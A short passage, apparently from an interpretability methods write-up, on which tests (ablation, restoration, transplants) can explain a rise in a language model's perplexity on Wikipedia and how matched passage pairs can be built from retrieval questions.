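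Transplants need matched pairs of passages, and most ordinary text has none, so they cannot directly explain a rise in perplexity on Wikipedia. The first three tests can run on the same passages as the original ablation, and so can restoration if it is measured by how much of the rise in loss disappears. For transplants, the retrieval questions in the profile are a practical starting point, because an experimenter can make a matched pair from each one by keeping the document and asking about a different fact.
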